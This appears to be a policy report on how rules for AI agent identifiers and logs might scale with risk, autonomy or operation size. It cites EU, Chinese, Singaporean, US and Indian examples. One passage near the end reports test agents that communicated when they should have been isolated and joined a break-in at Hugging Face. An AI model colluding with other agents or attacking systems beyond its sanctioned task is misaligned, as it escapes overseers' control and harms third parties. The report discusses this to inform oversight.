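| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The records follow a different pattern from the approvals. In the lowest tier, where no engineer watches, the system records how the agent classified the request and how confident it was for every action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The company can let the agent act alone on these requests partly because it keeps good records of them. This is another reason to doubt that light logs are enough for low-risk activity. However, this is one company's description of its own system, and it doesn't report how many errors the audits found.

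IMDA also applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps. It advises organisations to give the agent its own credentials, keep it away from devices that hold sensitive data, and log every action along with who or what was responsible. An organisation that follows this advice would log even the routine tasks of an employee's assistant. The advice is for organisations, so it doesn't cover someone who runs OpenClaw at home.

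### Where the grocery, invoice and general-purpose agents fall

The three regimes classify the household's grocery agent fairly similarly but differ much more on the firm's invoice agent. An agent that can do almost anything is hard to classify under any of them. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical firm that asks its general office agent to shortlist job applicants.

| Agent | EU | China | Singapore |
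|---|---|---|---|
| Household grocery agent | No required logs or registration | Probably the lighter tier | No duties for the family; identity and logging advised for a company that runs the agent |
| Invoice agent | No required logs or registration under the AI Act | Unclear whether it is office work or finance | Identity, logging and human approval of payments advised |
| General agent asked to shortlist applicants | Probably high-risk, with the firm taking on the provider's duties | Unclear whether hiring is a sensitive field | The firm should assess the task and limit the agent's access |

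The EU's treatment of the invoice agent is the clearest departure from the proposals of Chan and colleagues, who would give large transactions extra attention. The AI Act requires no more of the invoice agent than of the grocery agent. Bookkeeping laws partly fill this gap because they already require firms to keep records of their payments, though those records may not show why the agent sent the money.

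In China, the agent's treatment depends on whether a regulator classifies it by its office work, which suggests self-assessment, or by the fact that it moves money. Geopolitechs expects ordinary office agents to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection and logging, and financial risk-control agents to face much stricter filing and testing. An agent that only pays a firm's own bills seems closer to the office agent, but the *Implementation Opinions* don't specify which category applies.

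None of the regimes has a tier for an operator with 500 small agents. An operator that kept the catalogue Singapore recommends would know how many agents it had, but it wouldn't have to share the catalogue with anyone else.

General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify because their providers don't choose their tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, an office agent that books meeting rooms isn't high-risk. If a firm adopts it for hiring, Article 25 can make the firm its provider, because the firm has changed the agent's purpose to one the act lists as high-risk. It isn't clear whether a single instruction to shortlist applicants counts as such a change.

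A firm that becomes the provider would have to ensure that the agent keeps suitable logs, even if the agent runs on another company's servers. The European Union now requires the original provider to supply the firm with documentation, information about known weaknesses, and technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer of a general agent can therefore avoid the duty by excluding hiring and other listed uses in its terms. A manager who ignored those terms would be using an unregistered high-risk system, perhaps without adequate logs, and a regulator might learn of it only from a complaint.

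The EU can also require records to be kept for some general-purpose agents regardless of their risk tier. The amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT Agent. The office can order an operator it supervises to retain any data and documents the office needs to check compliance. This could preserve evidence from an agent that no one had classified as high-risk. An order can't recover what the provider has already deleted, and it doesn't cover a separate firm that merely uses the agent.

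China's sector-based tiers raise a similar problem, because one agent can work across several sectors. An AI personal assistant might plan a film night, summarise a medical report and fill in a government form in one afternoon. Regulators could require a filing for the whole product because of its most sensitive use, but that would also burden uses like planning a film night. They could instead expect the provider to block sensitive uses, which the provider would then have to recognise as they arise.

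Singapore's approach handles general-purpose agents best, since an organisation can assess tasks one at a time, as Dayos did. But the organisation must know the tasks in advance, and an agent that controls a computer can do almost anything a person could do with one. IMDA therefore advises organisations to use several agents with narrow roles rather than build a single all-powerful one. Narrow agents are easier to classify but lack some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose agent attractive.

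## The case for scaling requirements with autonomy

A rule based on autonomy could avoid some of the trouble with general-purpose agents, because a regulator would need to know only how closely people watch an agent, not what they will ask it to do. On this view, the duties to identify an agent and keep records should grow as its user supervises it less. A firm that lets its agent pay suppliers unattended would need much fuller records than one whose employee approves every invoice.

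### When nobody approves the steps

The main argument for scaling requirements with autonomy is that when nobody approves an agent's action, the agent's log may be the only evidence of what it did and why. Suppose a firm's agent pays 20,000 euros to a fraudster who posed as a supplier and emailed new bank details. If an employee approved the payment, investigators can ask her what she saw and why she agreed. If nobody approved it, they can still learn from the bank statement where the money went, but not whether the agent compared the new account with the old one.

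People also tend to be less involved in complex tasks, where the record would be hardest to reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

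*Can AI autonomously build, operate, and use the entire data stack?* (2025), a paper on automating companies' data systems, argues that fully autonomous agents need built-in records of their decisions, in a form that reveals any tampering. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says such a record should connect the user's request, the data the agent retrieved, its reasoning, its tool calls, any human approval and the final action. Rules for vehicle software already require this kind of traceability, but agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement.

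Autonomy also makes it harder to decide who should pay for a mistake. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, borrows from UK law on self-driving vehicles, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer while the car drives itself. Interface would similarly move liability for agents away from users as users lose control. Courts would then need to know who was in control at the time of the mistake, which logs and agent identifiers could help establish. The precedent was untested when the brief appeared because no such cars were in use on British roads.

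A log is better at showing what an agent did than why. Interface notes that an agent's written reasoning helps, but that the behaviour of AI models remains hard to explain. Investigators might learn that the agent skipped the check on the bank details without learning why. Knowing that it skipped the check may still be enough to settle who is liable.

A supervised agent may still need a log, because the employee who approved the payment may forget the details or leave the firm. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight and logging as separate duties, so a high-risk system needs both. It also cites a standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that requires logs of security-critical actions to include who approved each action and when. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.,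 2026) likewise lists traceable identity, auditability and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

### Five roles for the user

A rule based on autonomy needs a way to measure it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
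- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user can edit what the agent produces or take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
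- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't otherwise affect what it does.

"Operator" in this list means a user who directs the work, not the party that must meet a visibility requirement.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle. A level 3 agent writing a report might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Some evidence suggests that people think harder when an agent consults them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The gap may also arise because plans contain more to disagree with.

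Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is or how many tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Developers can therefore lower an agent's autonomy without weakening the underlying model. Interface sees this as an advantage of using autonomy in law, because developers who want lighter obligations would have a reason to add approval steps and other controls.

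### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's level of autonomy. The body could be a company, a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The certificate would set the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in.

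To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent will stay at or below a certain level of autonomy. The certifying body would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the body would issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

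A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the firm gave its invoice agent a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the developer would have to apply again, because the agent could now do something that might need approval. Minor changes could go through a faster review, but frequent model updates would still mean frequent renewals.

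Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for measuring autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person on standby gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help in later rounds until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

This assessment measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. An invoice agent that performs poorly might succeed only with constant help and score level 2, yet its owner could leave it running unattended all night, when a log would be most useful. An autonomy case could address this by showing that the agent stops when nobody responds, but the body would have to test that separately from the success rate.

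*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, instead proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight. This is cheaper and avoids the risks of running the agent, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't fully show how users and agents interact. There is no standard method yet. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers still disagree about what counts as an agent and that some areas of agent evaluation remain limited or inconsistent.

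### Which scales include identifiers or logs

A certificate shows others how independently an agent may act, much like an entry on an agent card. It doesn't require anyone to keep a log, so a regulator would have to decide what to require at each level. Other scales of autonomy have much the same gap.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale engineers use for self-driving cars to AI agents. Their six levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. They argue that more independent agents need stronger oversight, which supports scaling monitoring requirements rather than logging requirements. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

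*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for use at the oil company ExxonMobil. It has one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy that reviewers can allow. They choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable, and if it remains unacceptable at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the system. One agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data could run without step-by-step supervision, but the company requires supervision because a bad repair could corrupt other data.

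| Source | What its levels describe | Connection to identifiers or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Mentions activity logs only at level 5, where the user has little other means of following the agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much an agent does without direction | Ties levels to oversight in general and mentions identification only in passing |
| Zheng and colleagues | What an agent can do and what it may do | Describes permanent audit records and the passing on of users' identities in one deployed system, not as requirements for each level |
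| Interface | How much control the user has | Recommends logging, labels for agents' actions, and registration or approval for advanced agents |

Only Interface explicitly connects its scale to both identifiers and logs. It reserves registration for more autonomous agents but recommends logging in general, without specifying a different log for each level. The proposal that visibility requirements should rise with each level of autonomy therefore mostly extends work on oversight and liability.

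### The invoice agent at each level

The table below illustrates what such a rule might require of the firm's invoice agent. None of these authors proposes the requirements in it.

| Level | What the employee does | Identifier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes each payment, with the agent reading out figures on request | None | The firm's ordinary payment records |
| 2 | Prepares some payments and leaves others to the agent | "An AI agent prepared this", on the agent's payments | Who prepared each payment |
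| 3 | Answers the agent's questions about doubtful invoices | The same mark, on every payment | The questions, the answers and every tool call |
| 4 | Approves each payment | The firm's agent, by name | Every tool call, who approved the payment and what they saw |
| 5 | Can only watch the agent or switch it off | The particular running agent | Every input, output and tool call, in a tamper-evident form |

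In the fraud case, the level 4 log would show whether the employee's screen displayed the change of bank details. If it did, she may have been careless, and if it didn't, the fault may lie with the agent or its developer. At level 5, investigators would need the fraudster's email and the agent's response to it, because there would be no employee decision to examine.

The steps between levels are partly arbitrary. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval, and they conclude that the two pose similar risks. A rule that required a much more extensive log at level 5 would treat these agents very differently because of a single approval.

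### Users and developers can change the level

Users also change how much autonomy they give an agent. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. A tier based on how a new customer uses the agent could soon be out of date.

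An agent's level of autonomy can also vary within a single product. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. Agents that automate office work were at levels 1 or 2 while employees set them up, but often at levels 3 to 5 once running, when an incoming email could trigger them without human involvement.

Developers change the setting too. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval in Claude Code with an automated check as the default for many customers. A strict autonomy rule would move those customers to a heavier tier because a person no longer approves each action, even though they may be safer. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than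 usual. Still, the result suggests that approval is weak evidence that someone checked the action, even when operators aren't adding nominal approvals to qualify for a lighter tier.

Users who approve actions automatically may still be watching the agent. Experienced users in the earlier study interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. This evidence comes mainly from programming, where people can test the result before using it, which an accounts clerk can't do in the same way with a payment.

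Supporters of autonomy-based rules could respond by basing the tier on the highest level of autonomy an agent can reach, as a certificate would. The tier would then be stable, but someone who supervises the agent closely would have to keep the same log as someone who leaves it alone.

A better reply is to vary the level of logging with the approval setting. The software that runs an agent usually knows whether automatic approval is on, so it could keep a fuller log when the setting is on and a lighter one when it is off. If the invoice agent needed approval on weekdays but paid urgent bills by itself at weekends, only the weekend payments would need the level 5 log. The software would still have to record every change of setting so that investigators could tell which rule applied. These requirements would be harder to enforce against people who run an open-source agent at home, because they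 can alter its software.

### Harmless autonomy and dangerous work under supervision

The more serious problem is that a highly autonomous agent may do only harmless work. The most autonomous uses that Anthropic found included automatic meeting reminders and routine checks that a computer system was working, and Anthropic rated both as low-risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy level to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that can control a browser, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and can only affect the game.

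A rule based on autonomy alone would also work badly for the household's grocery agent. If the agent restocks the fridge without asking, it is close to level 5, and the rule would require one of the fullest logs. That log would show what the family eats and when they are away, but it would only provide evidence about very small losses.

Careful organisations may also give agents the least autonomy where mistakes would be worst. ExxonMobil allows its agent for assessing oil wells only to advise engineers, because a wrong decision could endanger people and be impossible to reverse. Feng and colleagues likewise consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work. A rule based only on autonomy would then require the least record-keeping for some of the most dangerous work. The engineers could explain their decisions, but investigators would still want to know what the agent had told the engineers.

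### Combining autonomy with stakes

Requirements can reflect both an agent's autonomy and the stakes of its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel pair autonomy with "efficacy", which reflects how much an agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. Interface takes a similar approach to liability. Its treatment of a level 4 agent depends partly on safeguards such as approval for transactions.

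The earlier model of logging costs shows why the two factors work well together. Suppose again that a full log costs 10 and makes 80% of any harm traceable. If an employee approved the action, suppose that investigators could trace 50% without the log, by questioning her and checking other records. If nobody approved it, they could trace only 10%. The log therefore adds 30 percentage points in the first case and 70 in the second. These numbers are invented, and its net value is

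(share traceable with the log − share traceable without it) × expected harm − cost.

| Expected harm | Employee approves | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| 20 | −4 | **4** |
| 50 | **5** | **25** |

An agent's autonomy affects whether a full log is worth keeping only when the expected harm is between about 14 and 33. Below that range, a full log isn't worth keeping however autonomous the agent is, and above it, the log is worth keeping even if someone approves each action.

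The result also depends on how careful the employee is. If she approves payments without reading them, investigators might trace only 20% of the harm without a log. A full log would then be worth 2 at an expected harm of 20, so the firm should keep one even though she approves the payments.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* shows how software could combine these factors, though it uses them to decide who must approve an action rather than how much to log. The main agent assigns each action to an approval tier based on the action's type, severity and reversibility, and on the agent's confidence in the finding behind it. If the agent misjudges an action, that action could proceed without the approval it needs. The log therefore records the reason for each assignment so that a reviewer can find such mistakes later.

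A simpler rule could require a full log if an action is very risky, or if it is moderately risky and nobody approved it. This would cover the unattended invoice agent but not the grocery agent or the operator with 500 agents.

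## The case for scaling requirements with the size of the operation

A rule based on autonomy and stakes still applies to each action separately, so it exempts an operator whose 500 agents place small orders. Supporters of scaling with size object that many small actions can add up to a large effect. They would base the requirements on the number of agents, the computing power they use, the volume of their transactions or the size of the business operating them.

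Suppose a fault makes a shopping agent overpay by 2 euros on every order. A family with one such agent may never notice. But if 500 agents have the same fault and each places one order a day, they waste 365,000 euros a year, which is more than the firm's invoice agent would lose by paying 18 fraudsters 20,000 euros each. Nobody is likely to investigate a single 2-euro loss, so the fault may go unnoticed until someone can see that all the orders came from one operator.

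Large fleets can also fail all at once. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same AI model may share its weaknesses. If each of the 500 agents has a 1% chance of wasting a 40-euro order, the expected loss is 200 euros per round of orders. If the agents all fail together or not at all, the expected loss is the same, but there is a 1% chance of losing 20,000 euros in a single round.

### What a regulator could count

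Chan and colleagues suggest finding large operations through compute providers. Running vast numbers of agents can greatly multiply one user's impact, but it takes a lot of computing power, which businesses usually rent because big data centres are cheaper to run. A compute provider could identify customers with large deployments, work out whether they are running agents, and ask for proof that they have adopted certain visibility measures. This could reach people who have no deployer because they download a model and run it themselves.

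Chan and colleagues suggest a law for businesses above a certain size. They don't specify whether to measure size by staff, sales or agents, and the choice makes a big difference.

| Measure | Who could count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The deployer | One agent may do a task alone or start 50 sub-agents to do it |
| Computing power | The compute provider | A hard maths problem may use more than thousands of scam emails |
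| Transactions | Banks, shops and platforms | Each sees only its own share |
| Staff or sales | Tax and company authorities | Two people can run 500 agents |

Another weakness of computing power as a measure of size is that agents are likely to need less of it as models and chips improve. If the amount needed for each agent halved every year, an operator whose 500 agents put it just below a fixed threshold could run 4,000 three years later without crossing it. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same activity.

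Compute providers would also have to learn more about their customers, because heavy use of a data centre could come from agents, video editing or weather forecasting. Chan and colleagues worry that providers could infer sensitive information while checking. They also worry that, since a few companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Asking only the largest customers what they are running would limit these problems, though some of them would have an incentive to lie.

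Transactions seem the best of the four measures for agents that buy, sell or pay, because they are closest to the effects regulators care about. Financial regulators already use this measure.

### The US rule for large traders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 13h-1 in July 2011. It applies to people and firms, whether or not they use software to trade. As SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) explains, anyone whose trades in exchange-listed securities reach any of these thresholds is a "large trader":

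| Period | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar day | 2 million | $20 million |
| One calendar month | 20 million | $200 million |

The monthly thresholds cover steady traders who never trade a very large amount in one day. Someone who trades $10 million on each of 21 trading days stays at half the daily threshold but reaches $210 million for the month.

A large trader must identify itself to the SEC, which assigns it a unique number. The trader gives that number to its brokers, who must add it and the time of execution to their records of its trades. The brokers must also report the trades to the SEC on request, and some must watch for customers who may have crossed the large-trader threshold without registering.

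Trades count together if the same person or company controls them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Large trader reporting* (2015) includes trading through other persons the trader controls. Control means the power to direct, directly or indirectly, how those persons are run. For example, if a parent company has three funds that each trade $8 million in a day, the parent is a large trader with a total of $24 million, although none of the funds would be one alone. According to Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 And Form 13H Large Trader Reporting*, the SEC focuses on the ultimate parent and forbids traders to split up accounts to avoid the rule.

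The SEC wanted the data partly to reconstruct trading after unusual volatility, and its final rule discusses the sudden market crash of 6 May 2010. Chan and colleagues cite the same crash as an example of automated traders setting off a destabilising feedback loop.

The heavier tier adds little record-keeping. Brokers already keep records of small customers' trades, so the number mainly helps the SEC put one trader's records together. A similar rule for agents might give a large operator one number to use with every bank and payment company. Investigators could then find all the orders affected by the 2-euro fault without the operator storing more about each family's shopping.

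Copying the rule would be difficult, however, because brokers know who their customers are, while website operators often don't. Two fleets that sign their requests with different keys could belong to the same company. Payment companies are better placed to apply such a rule because they already check who holds an account, but they would miss agents that only browse or send messages.

### India's rule for home-made trading algorithms

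India's securities regulator, SEBI, measures size by speed. Its rules define trading algorithms broadly enough to include an AI agent that places orders automatically. SEBI's circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, requires private investors who write their own algorithms to register them with the exchange only if they exceed a certain number of orders per second.

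The circular left an industry body to set the threshold with the exchanges and SEBI. In May 2025 the National Stock Exchange (NSE) set it at 10 orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Brokers must reject orders above that rate unless they come from a registered algorithm.

This threshold is very generous. An algorithm that placed 10 orders every second would place 225,000 in a trading day of six and a quarter hours. The broker Zerodha has its own limit of 3,000 a day, and staff replying to comments on Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025) said that very few people reach even that. The threshold also doesn't depend on the value of the orders, so an investor has to register to place 11 tiny orders in a second but not to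 place one enormous order every minute.

NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that every order a client sends through a broker's programming interface counts as an algorithmic order and needs a tag, even below the threshold of 10 orders per second. Orders below the threshold carry a generic tag that doesn't distinguish one algorithm from another, while a registered algorithm has its own identifier. SEBI had earlier drafted a rule that would have tagged only orders above the threshold, so it moved from exempting small users to giving them a lighter identifier.

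SEBI also lets an investor use a registered algorithm for a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not for anyone else. According to Zerodha, companies that offer algorithms to the public must register them no matter how slowly the algorithms trade. The threshold therefore exempts people who automate their own trading, but not small businesses that sell automation to others. A comparable rule for shopping agents would exempt a parent who built one for the family, but not a start-up with ten customers.

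Even the lighter tier burdens some investors. Those who use their own algorithms need a fixed internet address so that brokers can trace their orders, although family members can share one. A commenter on Zerodha's summary complained that local internet companies wouldn't sell fixed addresses to private customers, and asked for an exemption based on capital, profit or monthly orders. Another placed only about 12 orders a day and wondered whether he needed two addresses because he used two brokers. These are only two comments, but they show how a modest tracing requirement can be awkward for someone at home even when a company could meet it easily.

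SEBI also delayed the rules, which were due to start on 1 August 2025, after brokers and software companies asked for more time. SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready begin on 1 October and set 1 April 2026 as the start date for the rest.

By November 2026, the lighter treatment of personal use was already causing problems. The NSE warned brokers and algorithm companies not to misuse it by classing ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" people who write their own algorithms, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must now get each such client to confirm that they qualify, or face a penalty of 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 rupees. The penalty stops rising at 20 clients, so a broker with 2,000 unconfirmed clients would pay only 50 rupees for each.

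### When agents act together

An incident in July 2026 shows how counting agents individually can mislead. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

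A register that treated each agent as a separate operation would have listed 1,200 small operations and missed the large one they formed together. Measuring size by customers or sales would also have failed, because these agents were part of an internal test. Counting all the agents under OpenAI's control would have shown a large operation, and a size-based rule could then have required OpenAI to keep records that investigators could combine.

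The number of agents alone would still have been a poor guide to the danger, because 1,200 isolated agents would have been 1,200 separate tests. Communication made these agents a group, so the most useful records would show which agents exchanged messages and what they did next. Chan and colleagues suggest combining logs to find undesirable communication between agents and to learn how a malfunction spreads from one to another.

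Adding up agents by operator works in this case because the agents all belonged to one company. It wouldn't work for 20 small shops whose pricing agents all learned to keep prices high. None would be a large operation, and each agent's log might contain only sensible reactions to competitors' prices. Chan and colleagues propose watching for signs of collective behaviour, such as prices that move together, and using agent identifiers to trace which agents dealt with each other. That requires small operators' agents to have identifiers too.

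### Dangerous single agents and harmless fleets

Size is a poor measure of what one agent can do. A single agent with access to a laboratory that handles pathogens could do far more damage than 500 grocery agents, but a size threshold would exempt it. Criminals may also prefer to stay small. Chan and colleagues describe a user who builds one agent by combining AI systems from several deployers, where no single system is significant enough for its deployer to apply visibility measures.

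Conversely, a huge fleet of agents can be nearly harmless. If 10,000 agents each checked once an hour whether concert tickets had gone on sale, they could overload a small website. The website would need a way to limit their requests rather than a detailed log of what each fan wanted to see.

Another problem with justifying heavier logs by adding up small harms is that the burden of logging adds up too. In the earlier worked example, a full log produced a net loss of 6 on an activity with an expected harm of 5. Across 500 such activities, the loss would grow to 3,000 rather than become a gain.

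An operation's size matters more for measures with a fixed cost. Suppose registering an operator and giving it a common identifier costs 100, however many agents it runs, and makes 10% of the harm traceable by exposing patterns across its orders.

| Operation | Expected harm | Harm made traceable | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grocery agent | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | −99.5 |
| 500 agents | 2,500 | 250 | 100 | **150** |

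On these invented numbers, registration is worthwhile for any operator whose total expected harm exceeds 1,000, but full logs for every order are still not worthwhile. This suggests using the size of the operation to decide who must register, carry a common identifier or publish statistics, and the stakes of the action to decide how much detail to log.

That division would also be fairer to users. If a company with a million customers had to keep fuller logs of each order than a company with a thousand, families who chose the larger company would lose privacy even though their orders were no riskier.

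The argument changes if logging has large fixed costs, as it might for a firm that has to build its own system. A big operator can spread those costs over many orders, so it may be able to afford logs that a small one couldn't. But many small firms will buy agents with logging built in, which will mostly remove the difference.

### Europe's exemption for small organisations

A rule-maker could try to cover dangerous small operators by exempting small operators only when their activities are low-risk. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does something similar, and it shows how easily the exceptions to such an exemption can leave few operators exempt.

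Article 30 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep a record of how they handle personal data, including their purposes, the kinds of data and the people who receive it. This is a description of each type of activity, much less detailed than a log of every action. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees, unless their handling of data meets any of these conditions:

- it is likely to create a risk to people's rights and freedoms
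- it is more than occasional
- it includes sensitive data, such as health information, or data about criminal convictions

The second condition narrows the exemption the most. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, explained in a 2018 position paper that any one of the conditions removes the exemption. It gave the example of a small organisation that regularly handles data about its own staff. Because this processing isn't occasional, the organisation must keep a record of it, though it can leave out activities that meet none of the conditions. Almost any firm with a payroll therefore has to keep some records.

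The same wording would exempt hardly any businesses that use AI agents. Even a corner shop's agent that reorders stock every week acts more than occasionally, and regular, repetitive work is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring records only for activities likely to create a high risk. This would drop the condition about occasional use and make the exemption much more useful. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to the proposal for it to become law.

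For AI agents, removing the condition about occasional use seems more sensible than raising the employee limit. The number of employees is a reasonable guide to how much a firm does when people do the work, but a business with two employees and 500 agents would fall far below either limit. A rule for agents could instead exempt an operator only if both its total transactions and the risk of its activities are low. The family using a grocery agent would be exempt, but the operator of the 500-agent fleet could be excluded because of its transaction volume, and the laboratory because of its risk.

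## Two alternatives to tiers: one minimum for every agent, or no mandate

Thresholds and exemptions work only if somebody can tell which operators qualify for them. Two approaches avoid that problem. The law could require every agent to carry the same basic identifier or keep the same basic log. Or it could require neither and let shops, banks and other counterparties decide what to demand from the agents they deal with.

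### A minimum for every agent

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* would require every hosted agent to have an unalterable log of its actions and a way to refer decisions to a human. Regulated industries could add optional higher tiers to this mandatory baseline.

The paper, by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha, is a study of Agentverse, a platform where developers host and register agents. Dey and Viradecha thank the team at Fetch.ai, which developed Agentverse, but describe their work as independent. They clearly want the platform to succeed, and a mandatory baseline would create demand for services they urge it to build.

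Their audit is still fairly critical. Every agent on Agentverse has a cryptographic address, and the platform's register listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. But the platform kept only recent logs and offered no cryptographic proof that a particular agent had taken a particular action, so it had the universal identifier but not the universal log. Its search tool also returned at most 10,000 results, so a regulator using it couldn't have listed every agent in a broad category such as "data".

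One argument for a universal minimum is that a basic record costs little. In the earlier model of logging costs, a light log cost 1 and wasn't worth keeping for an expected harm below about 3.3. Suppose a barer record, with only the time, tool and counterparty, costs 0.1 and makes 5% of any harm traceable. It is then worth keeping for any expected harm above 2. Exempting a harmless activity would save only 0.1, so it isn't worth spending more than that to decide whether to exempt it.

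A second argument is that regulators can't classify agents without some record of them. A shop can't tell the family's grocery agent from one of the 500 agents in a fleet if neither carries an identifier. Exempting low-risk agents also makes evasion harder to spot, because a shop that detects an unmarked agent doesn't know whether its operator is exempt or breaking the rules. If every agent needs a mark, a missing mark is itself a breach. India's securities regulator did something similar when it gave slow trading algorithms a generic tag instead of leaving them untagged.

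Agents below any threshold can also cause harm, as with the shopping agents that each overpay by 2 euros or the small shops' pricing agents that all learn to keep prices high. If every agent had a basic identifier, investigators who noticed one such agent would have a way to find the others.

A minimum that requires only a mark showing that an AI agent is acting would help a shop count agents, but it wouldn't tell a fraud victim whom to contact. Dey and Viradecha's baseline covers only hosted agents, so it wouldn't cover an agent that someone runs on a laptop. If the higher tiers are optional, the operators who most need them may be the least likely to adopt them.

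That last problem is easy to solve by making the higher tiers compulsory. A universal minimum is compatible with requirements that increase above it. Its supporters disagree with people who favour risk-based tiers only about whether the lowest tier should have any requirements.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is planning an official identifier for agents. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). The codes would let agents act for people, companies or organisations within set limits, such as only viewing data or spending up to a fixed amount. The aim is to spare people from giving a bot their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026).

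The idea builds on a system that Estonians already use to act for one another. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) gives the example of an accountant who files a company's taxes under her own identity. The tax authority knows that she isn't the company's owner, what the owner has allowed her to do and when that permission ends. If the owner gives the job to an AI agent instead, the tax authority sees only the owner.

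In the design Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code in the same format as their national identity number, probably starting with 9. The code would belong to the person, who could let one or many agents act under it and change software without registering again. But a shared code would show whose agent acted without showing which one, so an investigator would still need a log.

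By October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the draft law no longer allowed companies to register agents, at least at first, and allowed each individual to register only one. The government would see how this worked before deciding on further steps. It isn't clear how the one-agent limit fits with a code that several agents can share.

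The exclusion of companies is surprising because *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had discussed registration as a way to make agents accountable before businesses rely on them. A month later, Liina Vahtras, as economy minister, promoted a bill that left businesses out. She gave the example of people who let an agent choose a flight and pay for it with their credit card.

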